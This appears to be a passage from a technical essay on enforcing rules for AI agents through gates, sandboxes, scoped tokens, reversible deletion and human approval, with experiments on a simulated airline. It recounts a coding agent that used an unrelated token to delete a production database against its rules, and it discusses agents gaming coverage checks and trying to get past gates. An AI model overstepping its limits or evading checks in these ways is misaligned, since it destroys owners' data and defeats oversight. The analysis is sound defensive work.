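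A mechanism can enforce the rule "Never modify upstream source code" once somebody has listed the directories that hold upstream code, meaning code the project takes from another project. It can then detect a violation from a single attempt to write to a file.

In the rule "Do not update dependencies without approval," dependencies are the outside software packages that a project uses. A program can easily detect an update, but the approval exists only in the conversation. The harness could give the user an approval button that records the package and version, and a gate could then read that record. The agent must not be able to write to the record.

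To enforce the instruction "Run the full test suite before committing", a check needs a log of earlier events as well as the test command. A commit saves a set of changes to the project's history. For a project in the programming language Go, Zheng and colleagues wrote a rule that stops a commit unless the command "go test" has run without failure since the last change to a Go file. Whoever writes such a check has to decide whether the tests must pass and whether they must come after the last edit, because the instruction doesn't specify either. Their check may also be looser than the instruction. Its condition names only "go test", so testing a single package would apparently satisfy it, although its error message calls for testing all packages.

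ActPlane can enforce the rule "Data read from .env must not reach the network," which protects the passwords and keys that a .env file usually holds. It labels every process that reads the file, then everything that process writes to, and so on, and it can block any labelled process from opening a connection. This also stops a process that has read the file from sending harmless data.

### "Never" and "eventually"

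The limit that the refund requirement runs into has a proof. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a requirement. Call the sequence of steps a run, and write P(σ) if the run σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce P only if three conditions hold:

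1. P judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If ¬P(τ), then ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ. An unacceptable beginning can't become acceptable later.
3. If ¬P(σ), then ¬P(τ) for some finite beginning τ of σ. Every violation happens at some definite step.

The second condition is necessary because the monitor has no information about the program's future steps. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject an unacceptable beginning even if a later step could repair it. Requirements that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they have the form "this never happens".

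The requirement "Every cancelled passenger eventually gets a refund" does not meet the second condition, because a run that ends after the cancellation is unacceptable, but the same run followed by a refund is fine. In a similar example from commerce, Schneider notes that a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop.

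The rule about the .env file does not meet the first condition. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on whether the message would have been different had the secret been different, which a single run does not show. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter requirement, as ActPlane does when it blocks harmless connections.

A gate that blocks a call and gives the agent a reason is milder than a monitor that halts the program. Schneider also considered this variation and found that it does not make more requirements enforceable.

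Of the clauses that Zheng and colleagues' agent wrote for the 607 requirements, 29% block an action before it happens and 5% terminate the offending process. The other 66% only send the agent a message as a reminder, so compliance still depends on the agent. ActPlane uses messages mainly for requirements of the form "do X", where there may be no forbidden action to block.

### Deadlines and exit conditions

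An operator can often add a time limit to a requirement that something eventually happen, so that a monitor can enforce it. For example, Schneider discusses the requirement that no user be denied a resource forever. A monitor can't enforce this because, however long a user has waited, they might still get access. A requirement that no user wait longer than a set maximum is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment.

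A monitor can enforce a maximum number of program steps by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, but it can't enforce a maximum number of seconds this way, because time keeps passing after the program halts. An airline could have its harness alert a clerk when a refund is ten minutes late, which would detect the delay but not prevent it.

A limit can be tied to a step in the agent's work instead of a time. A coding agent has to commit its changes, and a customer-service agent has to close the conversation. The harness carries out both actions, so it can block them. "Issue the refund eventually" can then be rewritten as "never close a conversation that has a cancellation without a refund", which a gate can check against the database.

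The new requirement is weaker than the old one. The agent might use up its budget or repeatedly fail to issue the refund, leaving the passenger waiting. But the conversation would stay open, where staff could find it, instead of closing as if the problem were resolved.

### Letting the harness do the step

The harness can do more than refuse an action. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can hold back a program's actions, add actions of their own, or both. It uses the term "edit automaton" for a monitor that can do both.

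They set two standards for such a monitor. Everything the monitor lets through must satisfy the requirement, and the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already satisfied the requirement. Without the second standard, a monitor could enforce almost any requirement by letting nothing through.

Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot handle a customer who pays first, because it cannot predict whether the customer will then take the apples. An edit automaton holds the payment back until the customer takes the apples, then releases both actions together. Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that end, an edit automaton can enforce any requirement that a program can check by examining each run on its own. The automaton holds back every action until the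 whole sequence so far is acceptable, then releases the held actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* extends the analysis to programs that may run forever and shows that edit automata can still enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

The proof assumes that delaying an action does no harm, which is often false for agents. An agent needs the results of a flight search before it can choose a flight, so the harness can't delay the search. Ligatti and colleagues found that when each action has to take effect before the program produces the next one, edit automata can enforce no more requirements than monitors that can only halt the program, unless something else already restricts what the program can do. Delay therefore suits actions whose results the agent doesn't need immediately, such as sending an email. The airline could hold a cancellation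 until the agent has also requested the refund, then carry out both in one database transaction.

Adding an action is often simpler. One project in the survey by Zheng and colleagues has a rule that its code generator should run again whenever a certain file changes. Zheng and colleagues translate the rule into a reminder to the agent when it commits. The harness could instead run the generator itself, so the agent would not have to remember. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in conventional access control, where a decision to grant access can come with an obligation, such as a step to take afterwards, and the component that enforces the decision carries it out.

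This works if the harness can perform the step and if doing it twice is harmless. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. A monitor can safely add a ticket check to every boarding because showing a ticket twice does no harm. A second refund would lose money, so a harness that issues refunds must first check whether the agent has already issued one. The first condition also rules out some steps. For example, a harness can regenerate code, but it can't write a useful explanation of a new feature in the project's manual.

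### Measurable substitutes for vague aims

When a requirement is too vague for a program to check, the operator can replace it with a measurable one. For example, a team that wants good tests might require them to run at least 80% of the lines of code. A program can calculate this percentage, called coverage, exactly and reject any change that leaves it below 80%.

Coverage doesn't measure most of what makes a test good. A test that runs every line and never checks a result reaches 100% coverage and finds hardly any bugs. The threshold might also block a sound change whose untested lines are trivial. An agent may widen the gap between coverage and test quality. If a gate reports 74% coverage, the agent's easiest way past it is to add tests that run more lines, whatever they check. Baracaldo lists a related problem, reward hacking, among the reasons not to rely on a model to police itself.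 In reward hacking, a model pursues the signal of success by undesirable means.

The operator should work out whether a substitute requirement will block acceptable work, let bad work through, or both. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter requirement also enforces the original, but may forbid acceptable runs as well, or in the extreme case all runs. The .env check is stricter in this way, so its only errors are wrongful blocks, as long as its labels catch every route the data can take. A looser substitute, such as "the tests must exist and pass", will rarely block good work but will let poor tests through. Coverage can err both ways, and so can a list of forbidden words used in place of "prevent hateful speech". The list misses a hateful sentence made of ordinary words and blocks a victim who quotes an insult in a complaint.

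A strict substitute may be justified for severe harms even if it wrongly blocks some acceptable actions. For matters of quality, a loose one can set a minimum while people or a second model judge the rest. Baracaldo similarly considers both the word list and a machine-learning model trained to detect hateful speech adequate, and suggests that using them together is sometimes suitable. Before relying on a substitute, the operator can run it on past cases that people have judged and count how often it wrongly blocks or wrongly allows something.

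### Prompts where a check was possible

Baracaldo sorts ways of enforcing requirements by how concretely the requirement is defined and how strictly it is enforced. Enforcement ranges from soft, which relies on a model and might fail, to hard, which uses fixed code. She approves of hard enforcement for concrete requirements. She also accepts soft enforcement for fuzzy ones, such as preventing a chatbot from flattering its users, because nobody has a deterministic method for that. In between, she places systems that break a complicated instruction into small parts and verify the model's work on each.

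Baracaldo considers it a mistake to rely on the prompt alone for a concrete requirement that fixed code could enforce. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database, the live data of a working service, after clear instructions not to change anything. She blames the reliance on an instruction when access controls were available. She does not object to also describing the requirement in the prompt to guide the agent's plans, as long as nobody mistakes the description for enforcement.

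Her classification rests on a survey of existing tools and on examples that she places on the scales by judgement. It also treats a lack of concreteness as the main obstacle to hard enforcement, but even a concrete requirement may not be enforceable. For example, "Do not update dependencies without approval" is concrete, but fixed code can't enforce it until somebody records the approvals. "Issue a refund eventually" is also concrete, but a gate can't enforce it without an exit condition or a harness that issues the refund.

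Putting such a requirement in a prompt is not always a mistake. Baracaldo includes τ-bench, the forerunner of the test suite with the simulated airline, among her examples of Pretty Please enforcement, because it puts the airline's policy in the prompt. But τ-bench measures whether agents follow a written policy, and it could not do so if the tools blocked every violation. We also can't tell from the survey by Zheng and colleagues how many developers have made this mistake, because they read the context files but did not check what else protected each project. A repository whose context file includes the rule "Never push to main directly" may also have a server that rejects the push.

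## Choosing the kind of mechanism and where to put it

An operator who decides to use a mechanism must then choose what kind to build and where to put it. The kinds range from removing the agent's means of doing the wrong thing to letting it act unless a person objects in time.

### Withholding the capability or the credential

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the airline's agent has no cancellation tool, nobody has to translate the fare policy into code, but a clerk has to handle every cancellation of a refundable ticket. Withholding a tool therefore suits capabilities the agent's job rarely requires.

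Removing a tool restricts an agent less when the agent also has a general-purpose one. Coding agents can usually run commands on a developer's computer, so what they can do on outside services depends on the credentials those commands can use. A common credential is an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove what it is allowed to do. The service checks the token on every request, whichever program sent it.

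Tokens can give broad or narrow access. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, has four levels of access, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. A token can cover a whole account, one team's workspace, or one project, and the fourth level gives outside apps only the permissions that a user has granted them. A project token can cover a single environment, a separate copy of a system such as "production", which serves real customers, or "staging", where developers try out changes. An agent that holds only a staging token can't access production.

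Narrow access limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. The airline's agent, for example, could cancel the wrong passenger's refundable booking. Railway's own connector for AI tools has a fixed set of tools, but Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue".

An operator can also let the agent use a credential without holding it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement for the web version of Claude Code. The agent's commands run in an isolated space, while the credentials for GitHub, the service that stores the code, stay outside it. When the agent pushes changes, a separate program checks that they are going to the branch the user configured, and only then attaches the real credential. As long as the configured branch isn't "main", this enforces the rule "Never push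 to main directly" without having to recognise the commands that might break it.

### Redesigning the tool

A developer can change a tool so that the agent no longer has to supply the detail it keeps getting wrong. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives an example from the company's 2024 work on an agent for SWE-bench. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths such as "src/main.py", whose meaning depends on the current directory, and the agent made mistakes after it had moved out of the project's main directory. Anthropic changed the tools to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and mean the same thing in every directory, and found that the model used them "flawlessly". The post advises developers to "poka-yoke" their tools, a manufacturing term for mistake-proofing.

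Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent made mistakes before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The new tool helps because the agent no longer has to keep track of its current directory, but an absolute path can still point to the wrong file.

The airline's refund tool could take a booking number but no amount, and calculate the refund from the fare. An arithmetic slip by the agent or a customer's insistence then can't change the sum. The agent also can't add £20 for a ruined holiday, so the airline might need a second tool for goodwill payments, with a cap. Redesigning a tool works best where the software can determine the right value, or where one form of the input is unambiguous.

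### Constraining the form of the output

Programs that receive a model's output often need it in JSON, a text format with named fields. A schema specifies the required fields and the type of value each one takes. Developers used to ask for the format in the prompt and retry when the model got it wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that in the company's own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time. A newer GPT-4o model, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, reached 93%. The same GPT-4o model scored 100% when OpenAI also constrained its output.

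The constraint acts each time the model picks its next piece of text. OpenAI converts the schema into a grammar, which determines the pieces that may follow what the model has already written. Call this permitted set V, and let p(t) be the model's own probability for the piece t. The constrained model then picks t with probability

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V, if t is in V, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise

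Training made malformed output rarer, whereas the constraint gives every malformed continuation a probability of zero. The first two results come from different models, so training on schemas may account for only part of the improvement between them. The 93% and 100% results come from the same model.

Despite the guarantee, the output could break the schema if the model refused the request or reached its length limit before finishing. The constraint also didn't work when the model made several tool calls at once.

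More importantly, OpenAI warns that the values inside the fields can be wrong even when the form is valid. As the formula shows, the model still chooses among the permitted pieces by its own probabilities. If a field accepts only "refundable" or "non-refundable", the model has to write one of them even when nothing in its input indicates which is true. Adding "unknown" to the list would let it avoid guessing. Similarly, a schema that required a company name in every AI disclosure would have accepted the false disclosures that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote in the 2026 study by Yang, He and Zhou.

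A schema can partly control content if the operator can list the correct values in advance. The airline could generate a schema for each customer that accepts only the numbers of that customer's refundable bookings. In 2024, however, OpenAI's system needed time to process each new schema, typically under ten seconds but up to a minute for complex ones. For lists that change with every customer, a check inside the tool would have been simpler.

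### Gating the action

A gate is suitable when an agent needs a capability in some cases but must not use it in others, and the call or the stored data shows which case applies. In Claude Code, developers can build gates as hooks, which the harness runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen, and recommends hooks and permissions instead.

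The harness runs every hook reliably, but two of the five types use a model to reach the verdict, so a team that wants a fixed answer has to choose one of the other three. The team also has to decide who can switch the gate off. Developers can change their own settings files, but they can't override managed settings, which an administrator installs on their machines. Managed settings are safer when the people the gate slows down could otherwise remove it, as with Norman's train drivers.

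A check on tool calls does not cover everything a running program does, and a capable agent may also try to get around a block. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a model reviews proposed actions in place of the user, therefore limits the number of refusals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the process. An operator could put the same limit on any gate, since an agent that is repeatedly refused is either stuck or still trying to get past the gate, and a person should look at the session in both cases.

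### Confining the process

A sandbox restricts what an agent's commands can reach, whatever those commands are. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code, released in October 2025, uses operating system features, so it also covers any program that a command starts. Commands can change files only in the current working directory and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic considers both restrictions necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out secret files, and an agent with free access to the file system could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

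For open-ended work, a sandbox has an advantage over a gate because the operator lists what the job needs, which is usually easier than listing every command that might do harm. But a sandbox can't block a forbidden cancellation while allowing a permitted one, because both are messages to the same approved server. It also doesn't protect what is inside it, so a coding agent can still delete a week of unsaved work from its own working directory. Somebody also has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

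### Checking the result before accepting it

Some work can stay provisional until a program has checked it. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduces an editor for coding agents that works this way. The agent specifies the first and last lines to replace and the new text. A linter then checks the edited file for mistakes such as invalid syntax. If it finds one, the editor discards the edit, shows the agent the error and the code before and after the edit, and asks it to try again.

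With GPT-4 Turbo, the complete system solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 10.3% without the editing command, when the agent had to change files with ordinary shell commands. The syntax check accounts for only part of this difference, because the editor also shows the agent the updated file after each change. The benefit might also be smaller today, because current models make fewer elementary mistakes than those of 2024.

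The editor prevents edits made with it from introducing the kinds of errors it rejects, but code with perfect syntax can still do the wrong thing. A test suite catches more errors, though human review remains crucial for judging whether a solution fits the wider system, according to Anthropic's guide to building agents.

When to run a check depends on how much it examines. A syntax check can run after every edit, because a file's syntax should usually be valid at each step. A full test suite would fail in the middle of most larger changes, when the agent has edited one file but not yet the others that depend on it. It makes more sense to run the tests at the commit, when the agent presents the work as finished.

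### Making the action reversible

If an operator can't specify in advance which deletions are wrong, it can keep all deleted data recoverable for a set period, an arrangement known as a "soft delete". According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), volumes (the storage that holds a database's files) that a program deletes through the company's API have been recoverable for 48 hours since spring 2026. Replit (2025), which offers a platform for building software with an agent, keeps certain deleted databases for seven days. When this feature launched, customers had to ask support staff to restore a database.

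A delay imposes an unusually small burden because it requires no judgement about the agent's intentions and blocks no legitimate work. However, it has to be long enough for somebody to notice the error. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before staff who work only on weekdays return. A seven-day delay would cover the weekend but require more storage.

The protection also covers only the layer where the operator built it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked the company to recover data that a command had deleted inside a database, pointing out that Railway had recently recovered another company's deleted volume. A reply explained that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards dealt with the deletion of a volume. This customer's volume still existed,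 and Railway had no reason to treat the change to its contents as a deletion.

### Asking a person

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands before it ran them. Human approval is the most flexible mechanism because a person can weigh things that no program can check, but its strength depends on whether the person reads the request. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

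A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

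The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and people might look harder at a command that could delete their own database. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were the same throughout, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved quickly.

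The time needed to read commands supports the same conclusion. Suppose that one command in 500 is dangerous and that a careful reading takes 20 seconds. A user would then spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command found, while the agent waits. Many users avoid this work. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

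Fewer approval prompts should help. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced them by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about commands that stayed inside the sandbox. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so having fewer prompts does not by itself make approval a strong check.

The content of the approval prompt may matter as much. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may have rejected most of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw any danger, but they had evidently read them. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes to a customer's systems into one list, which the user reviews before any of them takes effect. An operator who needs human approval should probably reserve it for a few consequential decisions and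 describe each one by its effect ("erase the production bookings") instead of showing a line of code.

A model that replaces the human approver doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions by employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

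### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account while the data was still missing, and most press reports rely on it.

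According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway. It found an API token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway one request, which Railway carried out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

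**The written rules.** When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule never to guess and another never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Crane writes that these match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. The second rule didn't literally cover the deletion, because git manages versions of code and has nothing to do with Railway's volumes. The agent compared the deletion to a destructive git command only afterwards. The first rule did apply, but it is too vague for any program to check. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it was mistaken about the facts, and a stricter prohibition might not have prevented the deletion. But the agent's explanation is weak evidence, as it was in Yue's case.

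Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab contradicts this with the list of four levels, but confirms that this token covered the whole account and concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint still has some merit. The project tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited to a project or an environment, so if the domains belonged to the production system, a token for that environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume. PocketOS needed a token limited by operation, so that it could only change domains.

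**Deletion and backups.** A customer who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate. The customer's backups didn't help, because Railway's *Backups* lists this caveat: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

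Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data centre fire, and Abdelwahab writes that the company restored all of the customer's data. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, in a message that appears in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Accounts that call the data permanently lost are therefore out of date, but the recovery came too late for the weekend's rentals.

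Several mechanisms could have changed the outcome, at different layers:

| Where | Mechanism | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Permission to change domains only | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Developer's computer | A sandbox that prevents the agent from reading unrelated files | The agent doesn't find the token |
| Network | A sandbox that blocks connections to Railway | The request never arrives, but the agent can't do legitimate work there either |
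| Harness | A gate against destructive calls | Stops the deletion if the gate recognises the request |
| Railway's API | Approval by a person through a separate channel | The deletion waits for an answer |
| Railway's API | A 48-hour delay | The service goes down, but PocketOS can restore the volume at once |
| Backups | A recent copy that the token can't delete | PocketOS loses only the data since that copy |

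The gate in the harness is the least certain of these, because somebody would have had to anticipate a deletion request to Railway during a staging task. The mechanisms at Railway's end don't need that foresight, because they apply to any deletion, whether the request comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. Railway had already built the delay, but applied it only to deletions made through the dashboard, which people use, and not through the API, which programs use.

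Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would be a poor choice, since an agent can type. Approval through a separate channel would be stronger, but it would interrupt automated scripts, whose authenticated requests, Abdelwahab explains, have always run without confirmation. The delay that Railway chose leaves those scripts working. It wouldn't have prevented the outage, but it would have shortened it from a weekend to the time PocketOS took to notice and undo the deletion.

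PocketOS couldn't have added a delay to another company's API, but it could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a daily copy of the database with a different provider. Keeping the copy wouldn't have required predicting what an agent might do, and it would also have protected against an employee's mistake or a failure at Railway.

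## What enforcement does to an agent's work: violations stopped, tasks completed, legitimate actions blocked

A gate that refuses a forbidden cancellation leaves the customer's request unfinished. The agent may then find a permitted solution, repeat the call or give up. The gate may also refuse a cancellation that the policy allows. To judge a mechanism, an operator therefore has to count the violations it stopped, the legitimate actions it blocked and the tasks the agent completed. Several experiments published in 2026 ran agents with and without enforcement and measured one or more of these.

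### Four gates at a simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on all 50 tasks of their simulated airline, running each task five times with gates and five times without, for 250 runs in each condition. The airline's tools carry out forbidden calls without an error. The main agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it had the airline's written policy in every run. A second model played the customer. A run succeeded if the benchmark's evaluator found the database in the correct state at the end.

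One gate blocks a cancellation unless the booking qualifies. A second blocks baggage updates that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy. A third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks any change to a record the agent hasn't read in the current session.

Without the gates, the agent succeeded in 74 runs (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool returned an error. These silent failures may not all be policy violations, because an agent can leave the database wrong by making a permitted change the customer didn't want or by omitting one the customer did want.

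With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 runs (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 15 new runs per task in each condition. Success rose from 30.8% without the gates to 43.1% with them, almost exactly the same gain.

The gain came mostly from tasks where the gates had something to refuse. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The overall gain is the average of the two, weighted by the number of tasks:

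(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 12.4 percentage points

A gate therefore helps only as often as the agent attempts what the gate forbids. In the same runs, the gain was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they had many such attempts. The effect in ordinary use should be smaller than in demonstrations on hand-picked cases.

In one task, the customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate relies on the booking record, so agents with gates solved this task in all 16 runs. Agents without gates solved it in at most 1 of 16. In another task, the gate repeatedly refused the agent's calls, and the agent failed all five runs because it never found a permitted plan. The gates refused at least one call in 83 of the 250 runs, compared with 31 additional successes.

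Reddy and colleagues also tried the same gates with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. Success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. GPT-5.2 still attempted calls that the gates refused in 43 of 250 runs. On the 18 tasks where this happened, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. Three of those tasks had worse results with the gates, which the researchers consider real harm caused by them.

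### Why consistency improved more than the average

Every customer expects the right treatment, so the airline cares about more than how the agent does on average. The table gives gpt-4o-mini's pass^k, its chance of succeeding on all k attempts.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

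If every task had the same 29.6% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row would be 0.296⁵, or about 0.2%. The measured figure of 8.0% is about 35 times higher because the tasks differ in difficulty. Write pᵢ for the agent's chance of success on task i. Then

pass^5 = (p₁⁵ + p₂⁵ + … + p₅₀⁵) / 50

Pass^5 raises each task's chance of success to the fifth power, which barely changes a chance near 100% but reduces a 50% chance to 3%. With five runs per task, it is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. Without gates, the agent solved 4 of the 50 tasks every time, which accounts for 20 of its 74 successes. The other 54 successes were spread over the remaining 46 tasks.

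With gates, the agent solved 13 tasks in every run, and these account for 65 of its 105 successes. The gates increased the number of tasks the agent always solves, rather than just adding a few lucky runs. A check that gives the same result every time should have this effect, because if a forbidden call is all that keeps the agent from succeeding, the gate blocks that call in every run.

However, some airline tasks may be easy to pass by doing nothing, since a refusal can be enough when the booking should stay as it is. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of τ-bench, the forerunner of this benchmark, in which an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%. That figure may not hold for the corrected tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, but it is higher than gpt-4o-mini's score without gates. A gate that keeps a non-refundable booking unchanged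 is working as intended, but the score doesn't show whether the agent also explained the decision properly or offered the customer an alternative.

### Which refusals were right

The average can rise even when one gate does mostly harm, so Reddy and colleagues audited the refusals. They counted a refusal as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution for the task makes the refused call, and as right otherwise. A gate's precision is the share of its refusals that were right. The audit pools several sets of runs and includes a fifth gate, for the cheapest "basic economy" fares, that they left out of the main test.

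| Gate | Refusals | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read the record first | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Of the gates' 320 refusals, 257 (80%) were correct. An operator who looked only at the overall rate would keep the baggage gate, even though it blocked twenty legitimate changes for every forbidden one.

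Some wrong refusals also do more harm than others. If an agent is refused a legitimate change because it hasn't read the record, it can read the record and try again, which adds one lookup. If the baggage gate has the wrong allowance, the agent can't make the correct call at all, and the customer doesn't get the bag.

Precision does not measure the violations a gate misses. A cancellation gate that refused only the most obvious cases would also score 100%. Reddy and colleagues do not report how many forbidden calls got past their gates, so the audit shows that the cancellation gate rarely or never blocks legitimate work, but not that it catches every forbidden call. The reference solution is also an imperfect standard. It contains one acceptable way to do the task, so refusing a harmless call could be counted as correct just because the reference solution did not use that call.

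The researchers also removed each of the five gates in turn. Success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate, and rose when they removed any of the others. The cancellation gate is the most useful of the five, but removing it lowered success only slightly, by much less than the five gates together had raised it. This does not support the researchers' conclusion that it accounts for almost all of the gain. They report no confidence intervals for these removals, so some of the differences may be noise. The results still give reason to question the other gates, including the passenger gate, which had perfect precision. A gate can be right every time it blocks an action and still not help the agent complete more tasks, because the agent may fail at those tasks for another reason. The airline might keep such a gate anyway if the violation it stops is serious.

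### Tools that already check

If the tool itself refuses forbidden calls, a gate adds little protection. Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight tasks from the benchmark's retail shop, where the cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending. Agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in one gate. When an agent corrected a refused call and tried again, the gate blocked calls that the tool would have accepted. The gate also prevented no violations that the tool would have allowed.

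A second control used BFCL, a function-calling benchmark in which bad calls generally return errors. A gate that checked whether the function existed blocked no calls in 200 test cases. The success rate was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it.

These controls support the explanation that gates help by stopping silent errors, but they also leave a single simulated airline as the study's only evidence of a gain. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, rules that code can check and tasks that tempt agents to break those rules, but did not find one. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and evaluated them on the same 50 tasks, without setting any aside. The replication used new runs of the same tasks, so it cannot rule out that the gates suit these tasks particularly well.

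Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether stating the gates' four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced the same gain. That comparison matters for choosing between a rule and a mechanism. They argue that stronger wording couldn't help when the customer deceives the agent, because the agent then knows the rule but is wrong about the facts. For the other failures, a better prompt could plausibly have recovered part of the gain, since wording alone made such a difference to the marker rule.

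### A fuller policy and three stronger models

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested a more ambitious mechanism called FORGE on the same airline. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and tracks which ones could have influenced others. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against several dozen rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. One rule blocks the booking of checked bags unless the customer has asked for them. A gate with access only to the call and the booking couldn't check this, because the request exists only in the conversation.

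Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each ran four times on each task, with and without FORGE. The agents had the written policy in both conditions, so the comparison shows what enforcement adds to the written policy.

| Airline tasks | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | pass^4 without | pass^4 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
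| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Mean | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |

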